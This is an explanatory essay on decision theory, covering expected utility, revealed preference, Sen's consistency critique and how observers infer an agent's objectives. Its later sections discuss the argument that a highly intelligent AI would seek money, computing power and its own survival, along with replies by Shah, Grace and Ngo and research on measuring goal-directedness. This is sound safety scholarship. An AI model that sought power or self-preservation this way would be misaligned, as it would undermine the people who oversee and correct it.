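# Rational with respect to what? Why optimising one objective does not make an agent rational about everything

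## What does it mean to call a choice rational?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options when it may not know how each will turn out. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The philosophers, economists and statisticians who work on the subject use "rational" more narrowly than most people do. They call a choice rational if no other available choice is better, given the agent's objective, beliefs and options. Changing any of these three can change whether the same act is rational.

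The objective is the standard for judging the choice. It may be a goal, such as catching the 8.15 train, or a rule that ranks the outcomes from best to worst. The beliefs are the agent's estimates of how likely each outcome is under each option. The options are the acts available to the agent at that moment. A taxi can be the best way to the airport during a rail strike and a waste of money the day after, even if the traveller's aims haven't changed.

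Jonathan Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, describes the core of instrumental rationality as taking "necessary and effective means to our ends". Someone who decides to give up smoking but keeps buying cigarettes falls short of that standard. The standard does not settle whether giving up was a good decision, and philosophers since David Hume have argued over whether reason can criticise ends at all.

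### Utility and expected utility

To compare options by arithmetic, decision theorists start with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that are better by the stated objective. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability:

EU(option) = Σ P(outcome, if the agent takes the option) × U(outcome)

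The standard theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose someone can choose between £50 for certain and a ticket with a 60% chance of £100 and a 40% chance of nothing. We can't tell which choice is rational without knowing the person's objective. Here are three possible objectives.

| Objective | Sure £50 | Ticket | Rational choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, every pound counting the same (utility = pounds) | 50 | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | Ticket |
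| Money, each extra pound counting for less (utility = square root of pounds) | √50 ≈ 7.07 | 0.6 × √100 = 6 | Sure £50 |
| Having £100 tonight (utility = 1 if so, 0 if not) | 0 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | Ticket |

On the square-root scale, the first £50 adds 7.07 and the second adds 2.93, so risking the first to get the second is not worth it at these odds. The person who needs £100 tonight might owe it to a creditor who won't accept less, in which case £50 is no better than nothing. Taking the same ticket is therefore rational under two objectives and irrational under a third.

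The rational choice also depends on the other two inputs, beliefs and available options. Someone with the square-root scale who believes the chance of winning is 75% should take the ticket, since its expected value on that scale is 7.5, compared with 7.07 for the sure sum (the break-even chance is about 71%). If a friend offers to lend £50, the person with the creditor should take the sure sum and the loan, which together clear the debt with no risk.

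The earliest theory ignored such differences. Its rule, which goes back to Blaise Pascal in the seventeenth century, valued a gamble at its average payout in money, the same for everybody. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli challenged this rule in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. He imagined a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The average payout is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would be unwise to refuse to buy it at that price. He reasoned that a gain matters less to people the more they already own, and proposed a logarithmic curve relating utility to total wealth. He also allowed for exceptions similar to the creditor case. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may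 value that gain more highly than a poorer man would.

In Bernoulli's best example, a merchant named Caius has goods on the way from Amsterdam that will sell for 10,000 rubles in St Petersburg. At that time of year, five ships in a hundred sink, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The average loss is only 500 rubles, so a merchant who values every ruble equally should never pay the premium. On the logarithmic curve, though, Caius should insure if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles, and take the risk if it is above that. Offering this contract makes sense only for an insurer with at least about 14,243 rubles. So signing can be rational for both a poorer merchant and a richer insurer.

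### Where the numbers come from

An objective has to specify how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. An umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows why. Suppose the chance of rain is 60%, and staying dry but carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4.

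The usual way to measure strength of preference is to ask about gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a person whose favourite holiday destination is Cardiff, followed by Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam is given a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If the person is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so Amsterdam could instead be 1 and Cardiff 5, which would make Bangkok 4. For the same reason, the numbers can't be used to compare how much different people value a destination. Two travellers could have the same figures even if one would love Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

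This procedure assumes that people rank lotteries by expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed what a person's preferences have to be like for that assumption to hold. They used four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
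- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third thing.

According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a person's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Such a person can be represented as maximising expected utility even if they calculate nothing and have never heard of utility, because the theorem concerns only the pattern of their preferences.

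None of the axioms mentions money, pleasure, health or anything else a person might want. A miser, a saint and a collector who ranks all outcomes by the number of buttons owned can each satisfy them. The theorem covers only lotteries whose odds are given. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the approach to the more common case in which agents must estimate the odds themselves, as a mountaineer does with the weather. In that case, the agent's preferences reveal both probabilities and utilities.

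In *Decision Theory*, Lara Buchak separates two readings of the instruction to maximise expected utility. On the first, you must maximise the expectation of the utility function you have. On the second, there need only be *some* utility function whose expectation you maximise. Satisfying the axioms guarantees only the second. Suppose the person with the creditor always chooses between gambles as the square-root scale dictates, and so takes the sure £50. The choices are consistent, but they leave the debt unpaid. Whether the person could be maximising the wrong function depends on what utility is. If it measures something real in a person that preferences may fail to reflect, such as strength of desire, then this is possible. If a utility function is only a summary of preferences, there is no other function the person should have maximised instead. On either view, an outside assessor can still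 compare the choices with a stated goal, such as clearing the debt.

In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais raised the most famous difficulty for the axioms, which concerns independence. In one version, a person first chooses between $2,400 for certain and a lottery of 100 tickets, in which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The person then chooses between a lottery in which 34 of the 100 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 pay $2,500, with the remaining tickets paying nothing. Many people take the certain sum in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. The second pair of options is the first pair with 66 of the $2,400 tickets made worthless in each option, so independence requires the same preference both times, and no utility function for money fits both choices. Some theorists conclude that these people are making a mistake, others that the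 axiom is too strict.

Risk aversion of this kind is one of four challenges to expected utility theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), along with infinite values, goods that may not be comparable and probabilities too vague to express as a single number. Expected utility is still the prevailing theory. The disputes are about how an agent should combine its values with its beliefs, so even a critic of expected utility needs to know what the agent values before judging its choice.

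### What the word leaves out

In everyday use "rational" picks up several other meanings, and most of the trouble comes from sliding between them.

Rationality differs from success, as two characters in Eric Pacuit's *Rationality* (2010) show. Bob checks three weather forecasts, all of which predict a gorgeous day, leaves his umbrella at home and gets soaked in a freak storm. Charles never looks at forecasts but consults a Ouija board, which on that day points to taking an umbrella, and he stays dry. If results determined rationality, Charles would be the rational one. If we judge each man by his own beliefs, Bob's choice is rational, but so is Charles's, because he believed the board. Pacuit's final definition therefore requires the agent to believe *soundly* that the act is the best prospect. Many decision theorists leave that requirement out and treat the quality of the beliefs as a separate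 question. The acts of a fanatic or a conspiracy theorist may fit their beliefs very well, so whether we call them rational can depend on whether we include the requirement.

A rational agent does not have to be well informed either. If a person wants gin and reasonably but falsely believes there is gin in the glass, it is rational for them to take a sip.

Being rational does not require being selfish, since a utility function can rank outcomes in any order. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners, or would rather die than let a child die, can maximise expected utility by acting on that preference. How cautious a rational agent should be also depends on its objective. Buchak points out that preferring a sure $100 to an even chance of $50 or $150 is not irrational. But playing safe would be irrational for someone who needs £100 tonight and can get it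 only by gambling.

Rationality is probably most easily confused with intelligence. Intelligence helps an agent find good means, and may be indispensable in a hard problem. But a statistics professor who is saving for a house and spends the savings on lottery tickets, knowing the odds exactly, is choosing badly by that objective, while a child who wants the larger of two slices of cake and takes it is choosing perfectly.

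Real agents also run out of time, memory and computing power long before they have compared every option. The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea of bounded rationality to account for these limits. A bounded agent often does what Simon called satisficing, which means setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it. Someone looking for a flat may decide on a maximum rent and a maximum commute, then sign for the first place that meets both. They may well miss a better flat, but if they have only one free weekend and each viewing takes time, this could be the best rule they are able to follow. These limits change what an assessor can fairly expect of an agent, but the agent still needs an objective, because "good enough" has to mean good enough for something. The limits also give agents a reason to be uneven across decisions, since effort spent on one is not available for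 the next.

### From one objective to another

The fact that a choice is optimal for objective A does not by itself show how good it is for objective B, because the calculation for A uses the agent's probabilities and the utility scale for A, but not the scale for B. The choice may be the best for B, the worst, or anything in between. Way gives the mild example of a trip from London to Paris. Flying may be the best way to get there, but it is useless for visiting friends who live along a slower route. A traveller who cares about both should perhaps take the slower route, though that judgement is about a different objective, one that includes visiting the friends.

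The words "by itself" are needed because a further fact may link A and B. B may be a means to A. For example, a racing driver who cares only about winning still has to look after the tyres. The same outcomes may also happen to be good for both. Anyone who wants to reason from A to B has to establish such a link, because the word "rational" does not provide one.

When there is no link, an agent can do badly at B in two ways. One is neglect, where B has no weight in what the agent is maximising. For example, a fund manager may be superb with clients' money and never think about the garden at home. The garden gets no attention, however easy it would be to improve. This behaviour isn't erratic, and the manager's preferences could satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

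The other is inconsistency, where the agent does pursue B, but erratically. Suppose the same manager wants more sleep, pays £30 one night for an extra hour of it, and gives up an hour for £5 the next, with nothing relevant different between the two nights. No single value for an hour of sleep fits both choices. The manager cares about sleep and is bad at getting it, whereas the garden was never in the running. (How far anyone can diagnose inconsistency without knowing the agent's purpose is a harder problem.)

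A bad result for B is not enough to show either. Way describes someone who wants both to finish a paper tonight and to see the last showing of a film. One desire will go unsatisfied whatever the person does, and that isn't irrational. If the person chooses the paper, the film still had some weight in the choice, but less than the paper.

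## Can choices be called inconsistent without knowing their purpose?

The fund manager who paid £30 for an extra hour of sleep one night, and gave up an hour for £5 the next, looked inconsistent only because we assumed that nothing relevant had changed between the two nights. If the manager had a big meeting after the first night and a day off after the second, both choices may have been sensible, but someone who sees only the payments can't know whether anything had changed. Economists have nevertheless long hoped to judge consistency from records of payments like these, without asking people what they want.

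The hope of identifying inconsistency from choices alone goes back to the American economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 set out to explain demand without measuring utility. Economists can observe what a shopper buys and what else the shopper could have afforded, but not the shopper's utility. If a person picks x when y is also available, economists say the person has revealed a preference for x over y. Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who has picked x over y must not pick y on another occasion when x is available. The rule refers only to choices. If an agent's choices obey enough rules of this kind, a single utility function could explain them all, which is what economists mean by calling the choices consistent.

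### One ranking for every menu

The simplest case has no prices, only menus. A choice function is a record of what an agent picks from every possible menu. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, give the condition under which one ranking of the options, from best to worst, explains the whole record. The condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives: whatever the agent chooses from a large menu, the agent must also choose from any smaller menu that contains it. Someone who picks a pear from a bowl of apples, pears and plums must still pick a pear after the plums run out. (The independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern is a different condition, about mixing lotteries.)

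An agent with a single ranking satisfies the condition, since the best item on a long list is still the best after others drop off. Conversely, if an agent satisfies the condition, we can build a ranking that predicts its choices. We put the agent's pick from the full list first, its pick from the remaining options second, and so on until nothing is left. For any menu, let h be the item that stands highest in this ranking. When the agent picked h during the procedure, h and everything ranked below it were available, including every item on the present menu. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the agent must pick h from the present menu too. The ranking therefore predicts every choice, and we have built it without knowing what any of the options are.

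### Shopping with prices

Real shoppers never face every possible menu. They buy baskets of several goods, given prices and a budget. The test for such choices is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). If a shopper buys basket x at prices p, and basket y would have cost no more (p·y ≤ p·x), the shopper has directly revealed that x is at least as good as y. If y would have cost less, the shopper has revealed that x is strictly better. These comparisons can form a chain, such as from x to y and from y to z. If a chain leads from x to z, GARP requires that the shopper never buy z when x would have cost less.

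In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases passes GARP if and only if some continuous and strictly increasing utility function could explain it (Afriat's theorem, as stated in Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*). "Strictly increasing" means that more of any good is always better. "Explain" means that each basket the shopper bought has at least as much utility as any other the shopper could have afforded at the time.

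Here is a shopper who fails.

| | Cost of 2 kg meat and 4 kg vegetables | Cost of 4 kg meat and 2 kg vegetables | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: meat £1 a kilo, vegetables £2 | £10 | £8 | 2 kg meat, 4 kg vegetables |
| Week 2: meat £2 a kilo, vegetables £1 | £8 | £10 | 4 kg meat, 2 kg vegetables |

In week 1 the shopper spends £10 on the vegetable-heavy basket when the meaty one costs £8. In week 2 the shopper spends £10 on the meaty basket when the vegetable-heavy one costs £8. These choices imply that each basket is strictly better than the other, which is impossible under any utility function.

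To measure how serious a failure is, economists often use the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in 1972. It relaxes the test by comparing each purchase only with baskets that cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent. The CCEI is the largest *e*, from 0 to 1, at which one increasing utility function can explain the data. In this example, the rejected baskets cost 80% of the money spent, so the contradiction survives at any *e* above 0.8. At 0.8 it disappears. If m is kilos of meat and v is kilos of vegetables, the utility function

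U = the smaller of (m + 2v) and (2m + v)

gives both baskets a utility of 8, and no basket costing £8 or less in either week has more. The CCEI is therefore 0.8. On this reading the shopper spent £10 each week on something no better than £8 would have bought, and wasted a fifth of the money.

But suppose the shopper was cooking for different guests each week, and the first party preferred vegetables while the second preferred meat. Let the first party's utility be m × v⁴ and the second's m⁴ × v. Each basket is then the best £10 could buy for that week's guests. Switching the two baskets would have saved £4 over the two weeks but cut each party's utility from 512 to 64. The purchases still fail GARP and the CCEI is still 0.8, though the shopper has made no mistake.

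### Cake and frog's legs

Amartya Sen made this kind of difficulty into a general objection in a presidential address to the Econometric Society. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms.

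One of Sen's examples is a guest at a tea party who likes cake but doesn't want to seem greedy, and so always takes the second-largest slice. The guest takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice if the host adds a large one. This breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the guest chooses the medium slice from three but not from two, even though the guest follows the same policy both times. A guest who took the medium slice both times would obey the axiom but fail at the objective, because the medium slice is the largest when there are only two.

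R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had described a similar case in 1957. In Kalai and colleagues' version, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. The diner doesn't want frog's legs, but a kitchen that serves them is probably good enough to be trusted with a steak.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out that the two examples break the axiom for different reasons. The cake-eater's aim can't be stated without mentioning the other slices. The diner's aim is a well-cooked meal, and the other dishes on the menu matter only as evidence about the cook. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, discuss another of Sen's cases in which the menu is evidence. A person accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but decides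 to stay at home on hearing that cocaine will be available too. The person's ranking may not have changed: tea in a house without cocaine comes first, then staying at home, then tea in a house with it. The news about the cocaine rules out the first option.

Sometimes a choice depends on how the menu came about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite the case of someone who reads the government's newspaper while many others are on sale, but stops reading papers altogether after the government bans all of them except its own and one that supports it. If we consider only the papers themselves, the official one went from best available to worse than nothing, but the change is easy to understand as a protest against censorship.

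Examples like these show that some violations are reasonable. Sen draws the stronger conclusion that choices alone can never settle whether they are inconsistent. A few examples of polite guests and wary diners would not be enough to establish this. Based on Bhattacharyya and colleagues' analysis, I think the support for it comes from a point about the axioms themselves.

Each axiom compares how an agent treats the same option on two occasions, so an observer must first decide what counts as the same option. A steak from a good kitchen and a steak from a bad one are the same option to a diner who cares only about eating steak, but not to one who cares about quality. The observer cannot tell from the record of orders which kind of diner placed them.

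### Describing the options again

One reply is that the observer has described the options badly. Kalai and colleagues note that the guest becomes rational once the description of each slice of cake includes how greedy it looks to take it. Suppose we treat "the medium slice when a larger one is left" and "the medium slice when it is the largest" as separate options. The guest then ranks the medium slice with a larger one left first, followed by the small slice, the medium slice as the largest, and the large slice. This ranking explains every choice, so the choices no longer violate the axiom.

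But redescribing outcomes in this way can make anyone's preferences consistent. The philosopher John Broome raised this problem in the 1990s, and *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) explains it using his character Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity. He says that cities are boring and mountains frightening, but that staying at home to avoid a mountain would be cowardly. If we treat "staying at home" and "staying at home like a coward" as different outcomes, his preferences form a consistent ranking, with the first at the top and the second at the bottom.

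In Filipović's own example, Herb is choosing shares and wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has odd feelings about seeing certain names side by side. We can remove this circle too, by treating "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different options. Since this works for any circle, a theory that always allows it does not rule out any preferences.

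Bhattacharyya and colleagues show the same thing formally. In their model, the theorist states which menus make a relevant difference to each option. If none do, the original test applies unchanged. If every menu does, then "steak from a menu of steak and chicken" is a different option from "steak from a menu of steak, chicken and frog's legs". No option then appears on two menus, so every possible choice function passes. A useful test has to treat some menus as relevant but not all, and the theorist needs to know what the agent cares about to decide which.

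We need to know what Maurice and Herb care about to tell that Herb's choices are inconsistent and Maurice's are not. Maurice cares about not being a coward, so staying at home means something different to him when the alternative he rejects is the mountain. Herb cares only about returns, and the return on Fiat shares is the same whichever company is listed next to them.

Broome tried to limit redescription with a rule that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Filipović objects that the rule is hard to apply without circularity. Suppose Maurice doesn't want to stay at home because he would end up watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly, having just refused to climb one. Whether that feeling makes the outcome count as different seems to depend on whether his preference is rational, which the rule was supposed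 to help us decide. Even a repaired rule would rely on a judgement about which preferences make sense, and that judgement does not come from the choices.

Bossert and Suzumura instead keep the options as they are and add a list of what a norm rules out, such as taking the last apple from a bowl. The agent must then choose the best option that the norm permits. They prove versions of the standard results with this addition, and conclude that the traditional theory and Sen's criticism can coexist. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reply that people don't always obey norms. Someone who has not eaten a mango for five years might take the last mango but leave the last pear. More importantly, the theorist can't write the list without already knowing which norms the agent accepts, so the method uses the outside information that Sen said was necessary.

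This seems right, and it changes what a failed test can establish. According to Bhattacharyya and colleagues, a violation shows that either the observer has not described the options as the agent sees them, or the agent does not choose consistently among the options so described, or both. They also think it is wrong to assume that every apparent inconsistency conceals a sensible concern. People do make mistakes, but an observer can call a choice a mistake only if the description has left out nothing the agent cares about.

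Revealed preference can still be useful despite this. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that the theory's users must appeal to mental states to some extent when they describe the options, but argues that they can still treat preferences themselves as patterns of behaviour. Sen (1995), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, also accepts that there are practical reasons to use consistency conditions, but argues that nobody can properly interpret them without referring to something outside the choices themselves.

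*Rational choice* proposes a behavioural test for sequences of decisions that does not include independence of irrelevant alternatives. Any outcome that an agent's step-by-step choices could lead to must be among those the agent would have chosen directly from everything the sequence could lead to. This puts only weak constraints on what people choose, so the test should label fewer reasonable people inconsistent. However, an observer still has to decide whether an outcome reached in stages is the same as one chosen directly. Someone who values having earned a promotion may not see being handed the job as the same outcome.

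### What a GARP test takes for granted

Anyone who treats a failure of GARP as a failure of rationality assumes a lot about the shopper's objective. GARP still looks more neutral than these disputes suggest, because baskets of food have weights and prices.

One assumption is that more is better. Without some condition of this kind, no choices could fail the test, since a shopper who was indifferent between all baskets could buy anything without contradiction. The example also relies on this assumption. In week 1, the meaty basket would have left the shopper with £2, enough for another 2 kg of meat. The shopper turned down that larger basket too, so the vegetable-heavy basket must be at least as good as 6 kg of meat and 2 kg of vegetables, and so strictly better than 4 kg and 2 kg. The last step fails for someone with a small fridge who would have to throw the extra meat away.

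The test also assumes stable tastes, because one utility function has to cover every purchase in the data. The dinner guests broke this assumption, and the weather can too. Chen and colleagues applied GARP to monthly meat and vegetable purchases at a supermarket chain in southern China from January 2019 to December 2020, and found that the season affected how consistent the purchases looked. A family that wants stews in winter and salads in summer may fail the test even if it always buys what it wants.

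A test that covers only some of what people buy requires a further assumption, which economists call separability. It means that how a shopper ranks combinations of the tested goods doesn't depend on anything outside the test. A test on meat and vegetables alone ignores fish in the freezer or a week of restaurant meals, either of which could change how much meat a sensible shopper wants. Grouping goods causes a related problem. Chen and colleagues added up all the meat a customer bought in a month and used the average price per kilo, weighted by quantity. Someone who switches from mince to steak therefore appears to face a higher price for meat, even if no price in the shop has changed.

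Experimenters can make these assumptions safer by controlling what is at stake. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, participants made 22 decisions about how to divide 100 tokens between two accounts. The tokens converted into cash at different rates, and only one account, chosen with a 50% chance for each, paid out. Most people want more cash, and their tastes have little time to change during a short series of decisions. Even so, a participant who mainly wants to get home may click through the screens almost at random. Their score would then measure how badly they pursued money, not how well they pursued an early finish.

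## How can an observer tell which objective an agent is pursuing?

Whatever a participant does, some utility function fits all of it. An experimenter who watches a bored participant for longer and finds such a function therefore learns nothing about what the participant really wants.

### A utility function for any behaviour

An agent's history is the complete record of what it observes and does. We can write a utility function that gives 1 to the history the agent actually produces and 0 to every other. If a robot moves left, right and right, this function gives 1 to left-right-right and 0 to the seven other possible histories, so the robot has maximised it. If the robot had moved differently, we could have written another function to fit. The function also doesn't help us predict the fourth move, because we have to see that move before we know which four-move history gets the 1.

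The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't rule this out, because a whole history can count as an outcome. Like redescribing the diner's steak by its menu, the construction adds context to the outcome, but it includes the whole history instead of only the menu.

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, used the construction against an argument that advanced AI would be dangerous. According to that argument, a highly intelligent agent would follow the principles of rationality and so satisfy the axioms, which means we could model it as maximising expected utility. On this view, such an agent would be dangerous because computing power, money and its own survival would help it with almost any goal.

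Shah accepts that we could model the agent this way, but denies that the danger follows. Shah's version of the construction applies to a policy, meaning a rule that fixes what the agent does after every possible history. The agent earns 1 whenever it acts as its policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser by this standard, yet it has no use for money or computing power. (A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible would be another matter, since it would have a reason to protect its power supply.)

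The claim that an agent maximises utility rules out some behaviour if its utility may depend only on outcomes in the ordinary sense, such as what it ends up with. Suppose an agent with an apple pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple, having known about all three offers in advance. If it cares only about its final fruit and money, and prefers more money to less, no utility function can explain these trades, because it could have refused every offer and kept the apple and the three pence. But if its utility can depend on the whole history, enjoyment of trading could explain them.

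We can also require the utility function to be simple. "It is trying to win" is a short description of a chess program, and it helps us predict moves in positions we have never seen. A function fitted to a robot's twitches must contain the whole pattern of twitches, so we might as well write down the pattern and leave utility out. Commenting on a later essay, Shah agrees that the argument about AI works if we assume that the agent cares about things and that those things are probably simple. But Shah objects that this assumes the agent has goals, which the argument was supposed to derive from its intelligence.

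That essay, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021), replies that coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences and beliefs, so an agent isn't coherent just because an outsider can fit a function to its behaviour. But then we need to know what those preferences are. In another comment on the essay, Richard Ngo objects that Grace ends up defining a preference by the actions it tends to produce, which brings back the original problem. Ngo compares utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. Doctors might find such a number useful for deciding whom to treat first, but they couldn't design an artificial liver by trying to give it as many health points as possible.

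How an agent came about can also be evidence of its objective. An observer who knows that a developer trained a system by rewarding results has some reason to expect the system to care about results. This evidence is hard to use at present. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance, but has yet to be developed.

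### Goals and ways of planning

An agent's behaviour depends on what it wants and on how it turns those wants into acts, so an observer who doesn't know how well the agent plans can't infer its wants from its acts. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises this problem. It describes an agent by a reward function R, which assigns a number to each act in each situation, and a planner p, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

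A mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it always turns toward the cheese. At least four pairs fit this behaviour. The last column shows what someone who wanted to help the mouse would do if they believed that pair was correct.

| Reward | Planner | How to help |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for cheese, −1 for none | Picks the act with the highest reward | Bring more cheese |
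| −1 for cheese, +1 for none | Picks the act with the lowest reward | Take the cheese away |
| 0 for everything | Turns toward cheese whatever the reward | Nothing makes any difference |
| 1 for whatever the mouse does, 0 for anything else | Picks the act with the highest reward | Let it carry on |

As in the first two rows, a perfect maximiser of R always behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of −R, because the minus signs cancel. The fourth row is the construction from the previous section, which is one possibility among many.

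Any reward function can fit any policy. The one-line proof pairs the reward function with a planner that produces that policy whatever reward it receives. Watching the mouse in more situations doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data, doesn't help us tell whether the mouse loves cheese or hates it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. To turn a program for one pair into a program for the opposite pair, we need only add instructions to reverse the planner and the reward, so the two programs have almost the same length.

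Simplicity can even favour the wrong answer. Running a correct pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, so no correct pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the last two rows are only the policy with a line or two added, so they are always among the simplest. The pair that people would call reasonable is probably longer. For a human, it would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts the price the person will pay, and why it shifts the price of chocolate more than that of wine.

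Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about which choices are mistakes. In a 1974 study of Allais's problem, for instance, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. The conjecture also has a technical gap, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the reasonable pair took a single character, but only if they already knew which pair was reasonable.

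A machine that tries to serve people by working out what they want from what they do could fail badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever such a machine does, some reward function fits its observations and makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

To narrow the possibilities, the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planning that observation cannot supply. The most common is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it makes mistakes but chooses better options more often than worse ones. For the mouse, this eliminates the second row, where the planner is reliably bad, and the third, where it ignores rewards. If we also require the reward to depend only on whether the mouse gets cheese, we also eliminate the fourth. These two modest assumptions leave only the natural answer.

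People's goals are harder to infer because many of their mistakes are systematic. If we assume that a smoker who has decided to quit is noisily rational, and see them buy cigarettes every day, we will conclude that they want to keep smoking. Researchers can build a particular bias into the planner, such as giving too much weight to the near future, but they must know which bias to include. People judge one another's aims and errors all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is possible only because people already share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible way to get it.

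### Scoring a candidate objective

A less ambitious approach is to propose an objective and measure how much it helps us predict the agent's behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

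The calculation has three steps. First, the observer chooses a candidate utility function U and lists the agent's options in each situation.

Second, the observer works out how an agent pursuing U would behave at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect. Many policies may reach the same level. A mouse that gets the cheese 90% of the time might turn toward it 90% of the time on either side, or always when it is on the left and 80% of the time when it is on the right. The method picks the policy with the highest entropy, which means the most random one, because that policy assumes least about the agent beyond its success. Here, it is 90% on both sides. For a single decision these policies all have the form

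π(act | situation) = exp(β × EU(act)) / Σ exp(β × EU(option)),

where the sum runs over all the options, and EU is the expected utility of each in that situation. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β rises it picks the best option more and more reliably. A negative β describes an agent that tends to pick the worst.

Third, the observer finds the β whose policy best predicts what the agent actually does, and compares it with pure guessing. With n options, the score is

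MEG = the average of ln π(act | situation) − ln(1/n),

where the average is over the agent's actual behaviour. If the agent makes several decisions, their scores add up.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse turns toward it 90% of the time. Let U be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting policy also turns toward the cheese 90% of the time, which requires β = ln 3, or about 1.10. The average log-probability of the mouse's behaviour under this policy is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33. Random guessing would give ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The score is the difference, about 0.37. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, the mouse turns toward the cheese 80% of the time and scores 0.19. A mouse that never misses scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

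A different objective, ending up on the left, scores zero. The mouse goes left half the time, so no value of β predicts its turns better than a coin toss does.

| Candidate objective | Best prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Get the cheese | Toward the cheese 90% of the time | 0.37 |
| End up on the left | Left 50% of the time | 0 |
| Make it rain tomorrow | Left 50% of the time | 0 |
| Avoid the cheese | Toward the cheese 90% of the time (β negative) | 0.37 |

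The mouse can't affect the weather, so both turns are equally good for making it rain and the policy is random at every β. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an objective the agent can't influence always scores zero. They also prove that the units of utility don't affect the score, because if we double U, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same.

We can read the score as a measure of evidence. If 18 of the mouse's 20 turns are toward the cheese, that record is about 1,570 times as likely under the cheese policy as under a policy of tossing a coin at each turn.

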